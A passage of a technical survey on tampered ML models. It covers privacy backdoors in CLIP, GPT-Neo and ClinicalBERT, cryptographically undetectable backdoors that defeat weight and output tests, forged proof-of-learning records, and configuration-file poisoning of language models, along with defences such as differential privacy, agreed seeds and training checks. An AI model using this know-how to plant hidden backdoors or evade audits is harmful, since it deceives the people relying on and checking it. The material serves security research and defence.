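Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, increase the difference by tampering with the pretrained model. For CLIP, which links images and text, the attacker trains the model to have a high loss on a list of target records while keeping it accurate on other data. Fine-tuning then sharply lowers the loss on any target that is in the victim's data, while the loss on the other targets tends to stay high.

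This worked poorly for language models, so the attacker does the opposite and makes the model memorise the targets. Fine-tuning then reinforces the targets that are in the fine-tuning data, while the model gradually forgets the others. In both cases, the attacker only needs to query the finished model and see its scores.

The table shows the share of training records that the attacker correctly identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of the records not used in training. The language models are GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, and ClinicalBERT.

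| Model and fine-tuning data | Clean model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo, text with personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| ClinicalBERT, medical notes | 2.4% | 93.3% |

Ordinary performance tests would hardly reveal the tampering. After fine-tuning, the tampered CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet was 74.8%, compared with 75.0% for the clean model, and GPT-Neo's loss on ordinary text was the same with or without tampering. The language results may overstate the danger for records that appear only once, because Wen and colleagues put ten copies of each GPT-Neo record into the fine-tuning data.

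The attack's success depends on the fine-tuning method. LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of additional weights, reduced the attacker's success on GPT-Neo from 87.4% to 32.6%. A version that also stores each frozen weight in 4 bits reduced it to 4.9%, but with somewhat higher loss on ordinary text. These methods were not designed for privacy, and they don't guarantee protection against a different attack.

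### Adding noise

Differential privacy does give a guarantee, and it holds for any weights the attacker might supply. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

δ is a small allowance for failure, unrelated to the δ in the gradient. When ε is small, removing any one example barely changes the probability of getting a given trained model. If δ is negligible and the attacker starts with even odds that a record was in the data, the attacker can become at most about 73% certain when ε = 1, but could become 99.97% certain when ε = 8.

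The standard method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each example and shrinks it if its overall size exceeds a limit. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise to every entry of the total before each update. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can do this on their own computer without having to trust the publisher.

In federated learning, how well noise protects users depends on who adds it. If the server adds it, a malicious server can read the gradients first or leave the noise out. If each user adds enough noise to protect their own gradient, they do not depend on the server, but the model becomes much less accurate. As a compromise, each user can add a small amount and rely on secure aggregation to combine it with everyone else's. With 100 other users, each user's noise then has only a tenth of the necessary standard deviation. If the server isolates one user by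 sending the others networks that produce zero gradients, it gets an update with too little noise to protect that user.

Many developers choose a large ε because they expect real attacks to achieve much less than the guarantee allows. Feng and Tramèr tested this assumption with a pretrained image model in which one neuron activates strongly on a target record and not at all on others. The target's gradient is therefore concentrated almost entirely in a few known weights, which is the worst case in the theory behind DP-SGD. The attacker compares the model's outputs on the target before and after fine-tuning.

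The measured leak was 64% of the permitted ε when the target was ε = 1, and 72 or 73% when it was 3, 5 or 8. With a guarantee of ε = 8, the attacker therefore achieved an effective ε of about 5.8. Feng and Tramèr conclude that values above 8, which a production federated learning system has used, are unsafe if the model's supplier is untrusted. These experiments used a small network with most of its layers frozen, which makes the attack easier to control. The guarantee held in every case, but a user who accepts a large ε cannot count on the real leak being much smaller.

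Recovering a whole image is harder than detecting a known record, because the attacker must recover each pixel separately. A gradient of size 1, spread over the 3,072 weights of a CIFAR-10 trap, contributes about 0.018 to each weight. If the size limit is 1 and the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in a single step is about 55 times as large as that contribution. An attacker who knows the target can detect it by adding up the expected changes over all the weights, but an attacker trying to read an unknown image cannot. A fairly loose guarantee can therefore stop these traps, while hiding whether a particular person's record was in the data requires a small ε and usually reduces accuracy more.

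## 2022 to 2026: random weights that hide a key

Backdoor scanners look for signs left by known backdoors, so they may miss a new design. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can give some networks a backdoor that no practical test can find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In two of their constructions, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used to generate the initial weights and does the rest of the training honestly.

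Their running example is a bank that hires a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. The key lets the firm alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The firm can then sell this service to applicants.

### What "undetectable" means

A test that reports a backdoor in 51% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of one percentage point. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as the problem size n grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, which rules out trying every possible key.

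Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor black-box undetectable if a user cannot detect it by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. They call it white-box undetectable if the user cannot detect it even with every weight and the training data.

Both guarantees are conditional. The proofs show that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also solve a problem for which nobody knows an efficient method. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, but most modern encryption depends on the same kind of assumption.

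### A signature check inside the network

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many signatures on other messages.

A simpler version does not use signatures. The attacker divides the input numbers into 100 groups and secretly labels each group "odd" or "even" at random. A small circuit beside the original network counts the non-negative numbers in each group. If every count matches its label, the circuit overrides the network's answer. An ordinary input has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of matching all the labels, so testing will not reveal the circuit. The attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number per group.

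Anyone who reads this network's weights can copy the pattern and use the backdoor too. A signature check prevents that, because the network then contains only the public key. The circuit treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and takes over the network's output only if the signature is valid.

This works for any type of model if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Without the signing key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Seeing altered loan applications does not help anyone forge new ones. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the circuit, so a user who examines the weights may notice it. The guarantee therefore suits a model that users can reach only through an online service.

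*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers. The signature check added considerable computation. The paper also proposes using the same mechanism for honest purposes, such as proving who owns a model.

Further training usually leaves the signature-checking circuit intact. The check fails on every ordinary input, so if the circuit ends in a ReLU or a step function, its weights receive no gradient, like those of a dead neuron.

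Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can protect a whole network from gradient descent. The attacker builds a larger network that runs three copies of the original side by side and outputs their majority vote. Changing one weight affects at most one copy, which the other two outvote, so every weight's gradient is zero and training changes nothing. The proof uses output neurons that give only 0 or 1 and does not cover weight decay. The protection is also easy to notice because the file contains three identical networks and fine-tuning has no effect.

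### Cosine features that change sign

The main white-box result concerns random Fourier features, a method from 2007 that uses a network with one hidden layer of cosines:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

Here gᵢ is row i of a matrix G, and gᵢ · x is a weighted sum of the inputs. The software draws G from a normal distribution and the offsets bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training leaves both unchanged and sets only the output weights wᵢ, so an attacker who controls the random draw also controls the first layer of the trained network.

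The attacker first picks a secret key k, a list with one number for each input feature, most of them zero, and then draws the rows of G so that each product gᵢ · k is very close to a half-integer, such as −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds k to an input. Because 2π is a full turn, this shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, plus or minus whole turns. The whole turns have no effect, and the half turn reverses the cosine's sign.

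For example, if a feature has g = (1.2, −0.4) and b = 0.9, and the input is x = (0.3, 0.5), then g · x + b = 0.16 + 0.9 = 1.06, and the feature is cos(2π · 1.06) = 0.93. If the key is k = (1, −0.75), then g · k = 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. Adding the key changes the input to (1.3, −0.25), which raises g · x + b by 1.5 to 2.56 and changes the feature to cos(2π · 2.56) = −0.93.

All the other features change sign as well. If their weighted sum was 0.8, it becomes about −0.8, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. This happens whatever output weights training produced, even if the training method was designed to make the classifier robust.

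The products are only approximately half-integers, so a sum already very close to zero might not change sign. The theorem therefore assumes that every input lies at least a small distance from the classifier's decision boundary. If only some inputs meet this condition, the guarantee covers only those.

The key in this toy example changes both inputs a lot. In the theorem, the attacker can choose any small ε and alter only about d^ε of the d inputs. With 10,000 inputs and ε = ½, the key alters about 100 of them.

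### Why tests miss the secret direction

The products g · k follow a normal distribution for ordinary random rows, but cluster in narrow, evenly spaced bands for tampered ones. In many dimensions, the tampered rows form thin parallel layers, which is why researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows k can compute the products and see the bands.

Without k, the user would have to guess the direction, and a guess only a few degrees off can mix in enough ordinary randomness to blur the bands into a smooth curve. Row and column averages, which expose reordered weights, look normal. The directions in which the rows vary most, which some backdoor detectors examine, also look normal.

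The formal argument relies on Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), the problem of telling samples with such hidden bands from ordinary random ones. Bruna, Regev and others proved in 2021 that an efficient method for CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems on lattices, which are regular, usually slanted grids of points in many dimensions. One of these problems is to estimate the distance between the two closest points, and another is to find a set of short steps that lead from one grid point to others in independent directions. The argument assumes that quantum computers cannot solve both problems efficiently, and encryption designed to withstand quantum computers rests on similar assumptions.

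An efficient test for backdoored cosine networks would also solve CLWE. Given rows of unknown origin, someone could train a network on top of them in the usual way and then run the test. The result would show whether the rows had bands.

A proof that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data would not rule out the backdoor, because the attacker does this too. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, for example by using a seed that the user and the trainer chose jointly.

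The result also limits what anyone can certify about robustness. Suppose a version of this training method produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool. An attacker with an undetectable backdoor for the method could deliver a classifier that looks just as robust but that anyone with the key could fool on every input.

### What the key is worth

The cosine backdoor uses the same key for every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting the original from the changed version. In the example, (1.3, −0.25) − (0.3, 0.5) = (1, −0.75). They can then use the backdoor themselves, or prove the tampering by multiplying the key by the rows of G. The signature version does not have this weakness.

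The key may also give its owner less power than it seems to. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that the owner can fool the classifier with a much smaller change to the input than naturally occurring adversarial examples need, about d^ε rather than √d, but they do not analyse how well an attacker could do without the key. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), such an attacker can efficiently outperform the key's owner. If so, the backdoor is well hidden but gives its owner no advantage over an outsider in fooling the classifier.

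### A narrower result for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second, narrower white-box construction for a very simple ReLU network with one hidden layer. The first layer is again random and untrained. The classifier averages the outputs of all the hidden neurons and answers "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold, which is the only value that training sets.

The attacker draws rows that vary slightly more than they should along a secret direction involving few of the input coordinates. Adding a multiple of this direction to an input spreads out the neurons' sums. If the sums are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the average ReLU output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, so a larger spread raises the average above the threshold. The backdoor can turn a "no" into a "yes" but not the reverse.

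Detecting the extra variation is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the search for a direction of high variance that uses few variables. The proof assumes that the "planted clique" problem is hard. That problem is to distinguish a random network from one that contains a small hidden group whose members are all linked to each other.

A short calculation suggests that this key adds little. Suppose the input has length 1, the attacker adds a change of length 1 at right angles to it, and the variance along the secret direction is 20% too high. The average output is about 0.40 without the change. Adding the key raises it to 0.59, but a change of the same length in almost any other direction raises it to 0.56. The output of this kind of network depends mainly on the size of the input, so anyone can push it towards "yes" by making the input larger.

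### The 2026 implementation

In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the cosine version to find out whether it requires special cryptographic software (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*). They needed only standard Python numerical libraries.

Six tests compared backdoored and clean models. Two checked whether the entries of the matrix G follow a normal distribution, and one looked for directions in which G varies too much. The other three compared the models' raw scores, how often they predicted each class, and how their confidence was distributed. None found a difference at the 5% significance level. On unaltered inputs, the backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and the clean model 68.4%.

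In the first version, the key changed only 86.9% of predictions because the products with the key strayed too far from half-integers. After the researchers corrected this, the key changed 99.8 to 99.9% of predictions, and the tests still found no difference. Results were similar when they varied how many of the inputs the key altered.

As a control, Collins and colleagues ran the same tests on two clean models and again found no difference. This shows that the tests do not raise false alarms, but not that they are sensitive enough to detect tampering. To show that, the researchers would need to run the tests on a model with a cruder backdoor and see whether the tests detect it.

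The theorem is much stronger than a pass on six standard tests because it covers every efficient test, including those that nobody has invented yet. But it describes what happens as networks grow and does not specify a safe size. The models in these experiments had at most 128 inputs. Collins and colleagues chose the sizes for convenience and warn against treating them as cryptographically secure. Small networks may be insecure even though the theorem holds, just as small numbers are easy to factor although factoring is hard in general.

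They did not reproduce the proof that connects CLWE to lattice problems, and they did not test detectors that choose each query based on earlier answers. They also left open whether the backdoor survives further training and whether adding noise to the inputs defeats it. They noted that someone who logs inputs might notice the same change recurring in unrelated inputs.

One of their control results supports the doubts about the key's value. A random fake key, presumably the same size as the real one, changed 49 to 50% of predictions. The researchers read this as evidence that only the real key works. But if different random keys act independently, an attacker who can query the model has a 97% chance of changing a given prediction within five attempts, so the real key saves them those attempts.

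### Further training and deeper networks

Retraining the output weights does not remove the cosine backdoor, because the sign change works for any output weights. A user who freezes the first layer and fine-tunes the rest therefore keeps the backdoor.

Training the first layer, however, can break the backdoor. Suppose training changes the row in the earlier example from (1.2, −0.4) to (1.3, −0.6). Its product with the key is then 1.75 instead of 1.5, so the key shifts the cosine by three quarters of a turn. This takes the feature from 1.00 to −0.06, instead of the −1.00 that a working backdoor would produce. If most rows drift this far, the key no longer reverses the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether an attacker could make a white-box backdoor survive such training. Their three-copy method would not solve the problem, because anyone who reads the weights can see the copies.

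In most networks in use, all layers are trained, so the 2022 white-box theorems do not apply to them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons the theorems are hard to extend. The proofs compare tampered weights with a known random distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of a pretrained model's weights. With several layers, the attacker must also ensure that the hidden signal survives the later layers.

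That paper adapts the sparse PCA idea to pretrained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) has a similar aim for convolutional networks and transformers, and hides the backdoor in the network's internal representations. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the first paper gives a computational guarantee, and the second reports that its backdoors withstood several defences in experiments. Both papers' assumptions differ from those of the 2022 work.

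In 2024, Kalavasis and others proposed another approach, which covers almost any network, including language models, but is far from practical. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart two that compute the same function. Bogdanov and colleagues note that even the honest models in this scheme must contain scrambled circuits, which ordinary training would never produce. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes an earlier method that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer. No efficient algorithm can trigger the resulting backdoor without the key, even given the weights, but the method does not fully hide that the model has been altered.

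Bogdanov and colleagues themselves prove a result for deep networks. It has three conditions:

- The first layer is a random normal matrix that reduces n inputs to a much smaller number m, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Leaky ReLU meets this condition, but plain ReLU does not, because it turns all negative sums into the same zero.
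- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values in an image file.

The key is a list of 1s and −1s whose dot product with every row of the first layer's weights is almost zero. For example, the row (0.5, 0.3, −0.8) and the key (1, 1, 1) give 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0. Adding the key to an input therefore hardly changes the first layer's output or the network's final output. This is the reverse of the cosine backdoor, in which a small change to the input produces a different answer. In a test on pictures of clothing, the network's outputs for an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer than its outputs for two different boots. If a system compares files by a network's outputs, an attacker might use such a pair to pass off an altered file as the original.

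In this case, if standard lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close as those the key's owner can find. The trainer could therefore also reveal the key to prove who made the model.

The backdoor's hiding is "statistical", meaning that it limits the advantage of any test, even one with unlimited computing power. For a first layer that reduces n inputs to m outputs, the limit is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. This limit is not negligible. It is roughly 10 percentage points for a layer that reduces 10,000 inputs to 100, and 50 for one that reduces them to 2,500. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can come close to this limit, so the backdoor is well hidden only if the first layer compresses the input heavily.

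### Averaging over noisy inputs

If no test can find a backdoor, a user can still try to make it useless. Goldwasser and colleagues propose to add random noise to each input several times, run the network on all the noisy copies and average the results. Call the averaged network h̃ and the standard deviation of the noise σ. For a network h whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, they prove that

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ 3.84 · ‖x − x′‖ / σ

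where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs. A key of length 1 can then change the output by at most 0.38 if σ = 10. This holds for any network, however maliciously somebody designed it.

Averaging can make the network less accurate, increasing its error by up to 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of inputs and L is the greatest rate at which the correct answer changes as the input changes. This guarantee is very weak for images. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, no two images are more than √d apart, so a correct answer that ranges from −1 to 1 requires L to be at least 2/√d. The bound on the extra error is then at least 4σ, and keeping it to 0.2 requires a σ of no more than 0.05. With σ at 0.05, the first formula guarantees that the output changes by less than 0.5 only for keys shorter than 0.0065. A key that short can change a single pixel by less than two of its 256 brightness levels.

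Averaging may work better in practice than these limits suggest, and the user can measure the averaged network's accuracy directly. But an attacker who knows σ can choose a larger key or protect a signature with an error-correcting code so that it stays readable despite the noise.

Averaging over noise would probably not help with the cosine networks that Collins and colleagues built. Random changes reversed about half of the networks' predictions, so averaging over noise at least as large as the key would leave an output near zero for every input.

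Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that averaging over nearby inputs helps only if the network is mostly right on them. A malicious trainer who wants to target one taxpayer, for example, can make the network wrong for every similar tax return too. These returns are so rare that overall accuracy hardly changes, and averaging over them gives the same wrong answer.

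### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper instead proposes querying the model far from the suspicious input, and compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts on a 12-hour clock but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, and an attacker has made sure that 7 + 5 is one of them. Instead of entering 7 + 5 directly, the user picks a random number, say 4, and has the program compute 7 + 4 = 11, then 5 − 4 = 1, then 11 + 1 = 0. The chance that at least one of these three random calculations is wrong is at most 45%, so the user repeats the process with other random numbers and takes the most common result.

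A similar method works for a model if the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. To predict the answer for an input x\*, the user runs the model on two random points that lie on a straight line with x\*, instead of on x\* itself, so anything the attacker has planted at x\* has no effect. Each point, taken alone, is distributed like ordinary data, so the model is probably right about it. Suppose the points are 2 and 3 units from x\* in the same direction, and the model's outputs there are 5 and 6. The output falls by 1 per unit towards x\*, so the prediction for x\* is 3. The user repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the predictions.

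Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this needs no labelled data and that the number of queries does not grow with n, the number of inputs, whereas learning a linear function from scratch needs a number of examples proportional to n. The drawback is that extending the line magnifies any error in the outputs, because the two points are usually much closer to each other than to x\*. With n = 100, the basic method needs a model accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs to give a prediction accurate to within 1. A refined version needs less accuracy if the noise in the correct labels is harmless. For polynomials, errors grow much faster as the degree rises.

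The paper also covers some yes-or-no functions, such as those that depend on only a few inputs and those that a shallow decision tree can compute. For these functions, the user queries the model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then re-estimates their effects from trustworthy data. This produces a complete new model that is practically independent of what the attacker planted.

None of these methods requires access to the weights or trust in the trainer. The user needs a small labelled sample to check that the model is accurate on average, and needs to know that the correct answers follow one of these simple patterns. The proofs for linear functions also require inputs spread evenly over a known region. In 2024, Christiano, Hilton and others separately analysed a setting where the defender has the weights but the attacker chooses the task. They also found that defence is possible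 in some cases and not in others.

Most problems that people use neural networks for don't have such a simple structure. Most points on a straight line through two random photographs are meaningless blends, and nobody has shown how to use a model's answers about some photographs to work out what an unrelated photograph depicts.

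## 2021 to 2026: proving where initial weights came from

A client who cannot find a hidden key in random weights can still check where the random numbers came from. Software draws them with a pseudorandom generator, a program that always produces the same random-looking numbers from the same seed. Anyone with the program and the seed can regenerate the weights and compare them with the ones the trainer used, without knowing what an attack would look like.

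### Agreeing on a seed

Requiring a trainer to reveal the seed already rules out some adversarial initialisations. A 256-bit seed has only about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and an honest draw of a large layer is so unlikely to give the reordered arrangement that almost certainly no seed produces it.

But a trainer who chooses the seed without anyone else's involvement can try many and keep a bad one. For a 4 by 4 matrix, finding a seed that gives the reordered arrangement takes about 13,000 attempts on average. Some of Grosse and colleagues' larger, clean networks also learned badly by chance, and a saboteur could search for a seed that gives such a result.

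The client should therefore help to choose the seed. Cryptographers call the following kind of exchange coin flipping:

1. The trainer picks a random number and sends the client a hash of it. A hash function turns any data into a short string. Nobody can efficiently find two inputs with the same hash, or recover a long random input from its hash.
2. The client picks another random number and sends it to the trainer.
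3. The trainer reveals the first number, and the client checks that it matches the hash.
4. Both add the two numbers and use the result as the seed.
5. The client generates the initial weights from this seed and compares them with the trainer's.

Suppose seeds run from 0 to 99. The trainer picks 37 and sends its hash to the client, who answers with 85. The sum is 122, which wraps around to give a seed of 22. Without the hash, a trainer who wanted the seed 50 could wait for the 85 and then claim to have picked 65. The hash commits the trainer to 37, so if the client picks at random, the trainer cannot influence the result. In practice the numbers would need about 77 digits, because with only 100 possibilities the client could hash them all and find the 37.

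A trainer who dislikes the seed 22 may still claim that the computer crashed and ask to restart. Each restart gives the trainer another chance at a bad seed, so the client should allow very few restarts.

The two sides also have to agree on the random number generator, the library version, the order in which the program creates layers and the processor type, since any of these can change the numbers a seed produces. The client should get its software from a different source than the trainer, because their weights will match if both use the same tampered initialiser.

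Even then, the weights may differ in the last decimal places, because processors can round functions such as logarithms differently. The client must accept these tiny differences, but the trainer cannot hide much in them. To plant the cosine backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer must move each row's product with the key to a half-integer, an average distance of about 0.25. If the key changes 100 inputs by at most 1 each and the client accepts differences of up to 0.000001 per weight, the trainer can move the product by at most 0.0001.

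An agreed seed therefore prevents a hired trainer from starting with reordered weights, planted randomness, or weights trained on random labels and presented as a fresh random draw. Users in federated learning could also use an agreed seed to detect trap weights, but only in the first round.

The check covers only the initial weights. A trainer can begin with the agreed weights and then train on poisoned data, run altered code, or discard the result and deliver another model. In the cosine construction, training never changes the first layer, so the client can find that layer's agreed weights in the finished model. Most networks train every layer, so the client needs evidence that the finished model came from the agreed weights. A seed also doesn't help with a pretrained model, because its weights come from training and not directly from a random number generator.

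### Recording the training run

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a record that links initial weights to a finished model. They wanted to settle disputes over model ownership and to check work done on other people's computers. They were not looking for backdoors, but a client who hires a trainer could use the same record.

During training, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the order of the training examples, a cryptographic signature of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier later picks some of the intervals, loads the weights saved at the start of each, repeats the training steps, and compares the result with the next saved weights. The record passes if every difference is below a set tolerance.

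Checking takes less computation than training because the verifier repeats only part of the run. In the main experiments, networks trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. If the trainer saves the weights every ten steps and the verifier repeats five intervals per epoch, the verifier runs 10,000 steps, about 13% of the total.

Storage is a bigger problem for large models. The same schedule produces 7,800 copies of the weights, which take up about 8 gigabytes for ResNet-20, a small image network with about 270,000 weights. For a language model with 7 billion weights stored in 16 bits each, they would take up about 109 terabytes. Saving copies less often takes less space, but the verifier then has to repeat longer stretches of training.

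Jia and colleagues recommend checking the largest updates in each epoch. Someone who has stolen a model might train another network for a short time and join its training record to that of the stolen model. The weights jump at the join by far more than in any real training step, so checking only the largest update in each epoch finds it. Checking the same number of steps at random would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

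The verifier also tests whether the first saved weights fit the random distribution that the trainer claims to have used. Jia and colleagues apply the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each layer. At least one layer failed the test at the 1% significance level after an average of seven training updates for ResNet-20 and one for the larger ResNet-50, when the networks were still barely better than guessing.

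The record's weak point against adversarial initialisation is that the test ignores the order of the weights, so a reordered matrix passes. A trainer could start from reordered weights, train honestly and deliver a valid record of a sabotaged network. The cosine backdoor would also pass, since its entries look normal individually. An agreed seed closes this gap because it determines the value of the weight at each position.

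The verifier should also use a stricter significance level for each layer when it tests several. Jia and colleagues mention this correction only for layers whose initial weights depend on each other, but independent layers need it too. If the verifier tests 50 independent layers at the 1% level and rejects the record when any layer fails, it will wrongly reject about 40% of honest records.

If training starts from a pretrained model, the trainer must also supply a record for that model and for every earlier model it came from. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. Without it, a thief could fine-tune a stolen model for a few steps and claim to have started from lucky random weights. Longer chains are more likely to fail even when every record is honest. If each honest record passes 95% of the time, a chain of five passes only 77% of the time. The chain also requires the original publisher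 to have kept a record, because the trainer cannot create one afterwards.

### Why repeated training gives different numbers

The verifier has to allow a tolerance because computers round numbers. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 leaves 1. Graphics processors split large sums among many parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order each time, so the same training step can give slightly different weights.

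These differences grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues measured them on CIFAR-10, using a scale on which two independently trained networks are a distance of 1 apart. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001, while repeating the whole run with the same initial weights and data order gave an error of about 0.96. The verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training rather than retrain the whole model and compare the end results.

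Software can force many operations to run in a fixed order. This reduced the error over the whole run to about 0.57 for ResNet-20, but it made training much slower and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It did not reduce the error for ResNet-50.

Comparing hashes does not work either, since changing a single digit of one weight changes the hash completely. The verifier has to compare the weights themselves and decide how much difference to accept.

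### Forged records

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described the first published attack, which exploits the tolerance. The forger invents a training history for a finished model by making up intermediate weights, each set within the tolerance of the one before. They then alter the training images slightly until the gradients almost vanish. When the verifier repeats a step, the weights hardly move, so they stay within the tolerance of the next invented set.

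Zhang and colleagues also had to forge initial weights that were close to the finished model's weights and still passed the distribution test. They drew random values from the required distribution and arranged them to match the ranking of the finished weights, with the largest value where the finished model has its largest weight, then the second largest, and so on. If the finished weights are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and the random draws are 0.05, 0.3 and −0.4, the forged initial weights are 0.3, −0.4 and 0.05. This method uses the same loophole as the reordering attack for a different purpose, and an agreed seed would prevent it.

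*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a reply from the group that proposed the method, accepts that forgers can beat it but disputes how well the published attacks worked. Another version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues trains briefly and then jumps to the finished model with one altered batch of data, but neither group got this to work. Fang and colleagues think it failed because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, too few to steer the 270,000 weights of ResNet-20. The version with small steps worked on CIFAR-100 with 100 training steps between saved weights and a tolerance of 0.1. It failed when they reduced both the interval and the tolerance about tenfold, which a verifier is free to do.

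Fang and colleagues then presented an attack that needed much less computation. The forger draws a straight line from the initial weights to the finished model, saves points along it, and reports a learning rate close to zero. For example, if one weight has to go from 0.2 to 0.7 and the tolerance is 0.008, the forger can record 500 steps of 0.001 each. The verifier loads 0.200, repeats the step with the tiny learning rate and gets 0.200 again, while the record gives 0.201. The difference is within the tolerance, so this step passes, as do the other 499.

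The training data can be random numbers, because the data have practically no effect at this learning rate. Each recorded step takes less computation than running the network once on its input. With ten steps between saved weights, the attack by Zhang and colleagues needs at least 440 such runs.

An agreed seed does not prevent this forgery, because the forger can draw the line from any starting point. A dishonest trainer could therefore connect the agreed initial weights to a backdoored model trained elsewhere. In an ownership dispute, the trainer chose the learning rate, but a client who hires a trainer can specify it and would immediately reject a record with a rate near zero. The forger would then have to alter the data to make the gradients vanish, which the client can make harder by fixing the data in advance.

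A forger can also exploit a verifier that checks only the largest updates, by making a few real steps per epoch with a very high learning rate and inventing the rest. When Fang and colleagues assumed five checks per epoch, the forger always managed to steer the verifier to the five real updates. Jia and colleagues had foreseen this and suggested also checking some random updates, or watching for sudden drops in accuracy. Random checks would catch large invented steps, but not those small enough to fit within the tolerance.

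Fang and colleagues found that replacing the fixed tolerance with one based on step size stopped all the attacks known at the time. The difference between the recorded step and the repeated one must be smaller than either step. In the example, the recorded step is 0.001 and the repeated one is practically zero, so a difference of 0.001 is too large and the record fails.

They do not claim that this is secure. Nobody has an exact description of how rounding errors behave during training, so nobody can prove how far the tolerance can be tightened against forgers without rejecting honest records. They conclude that a provably robust check requires a better theory of how networks train. In the meantime, they see promise in making trainers commit in advance, especially to the data.

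### Checking the data as well

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) extended the idea to the training data. In its scheme, a trainer has to convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. The scheme also lets the trainer commit to a random seed that the verifier can check.

The scheme also uses the fact that networks temporarily overfit to examples they have just seen, then partly forget them. If the record lists an example shortly before a saved set of weights, those weights should do slightly better on it than on similar examples the network has not seen. Weights that a forger makes by interpolating in a straight line between two models should not show this pattern, whatever data the forger lists. In experiments, the checks caught a wide range of attacks, including all those then known from research on proof-of-learning.

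A training record can be accurate even if the training was poisoned. If the trainer adds mislabelled images with a yellow square in the corner, the verifier can repeat every step correctly and arrive at the same backdoored network. The record does give the verifier more to inspect than the weights alone, because it identifies the training examples. But somebody has to recognise the harmful ones, and the trainer has to share the data with the verifier, which may be a problem if the data is private.

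### Signed files and rebuilt libraries

People who download a model or a library usually get a file without a training record. They can check that nobody has changed the file by comparing its hash with the checksum the publisher lists. But an attacker who can replace the file on a website can often replace the checksum next to it. A digital signature is safer because only someone with the publisher's secret key can produce it.

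A signature shows who published a file, but not that the file is harmless. A model can carry a valid signature even if the publisher planted a latent backdoor in it, a thief signed it with the publisher's key, or the publisher unknowingly trained it with a tampered library. Signatures help when the user trusts the publisher but not the way the file was delivered.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) reports that checking model weights and program files was routine by 2026, but that the smaller text files around a model got much less protection. These include configuration files and wrappers, the scripts that prepare the model's input and process its output. Arif and colleagues built a wrapper that altered a model's answers only when it found matching values in a configuration file, and tested it with fifteen language and image-and-language models.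 The weights were unchanged from the original publisher's release, so a signature on the weights alone would still have been valid.

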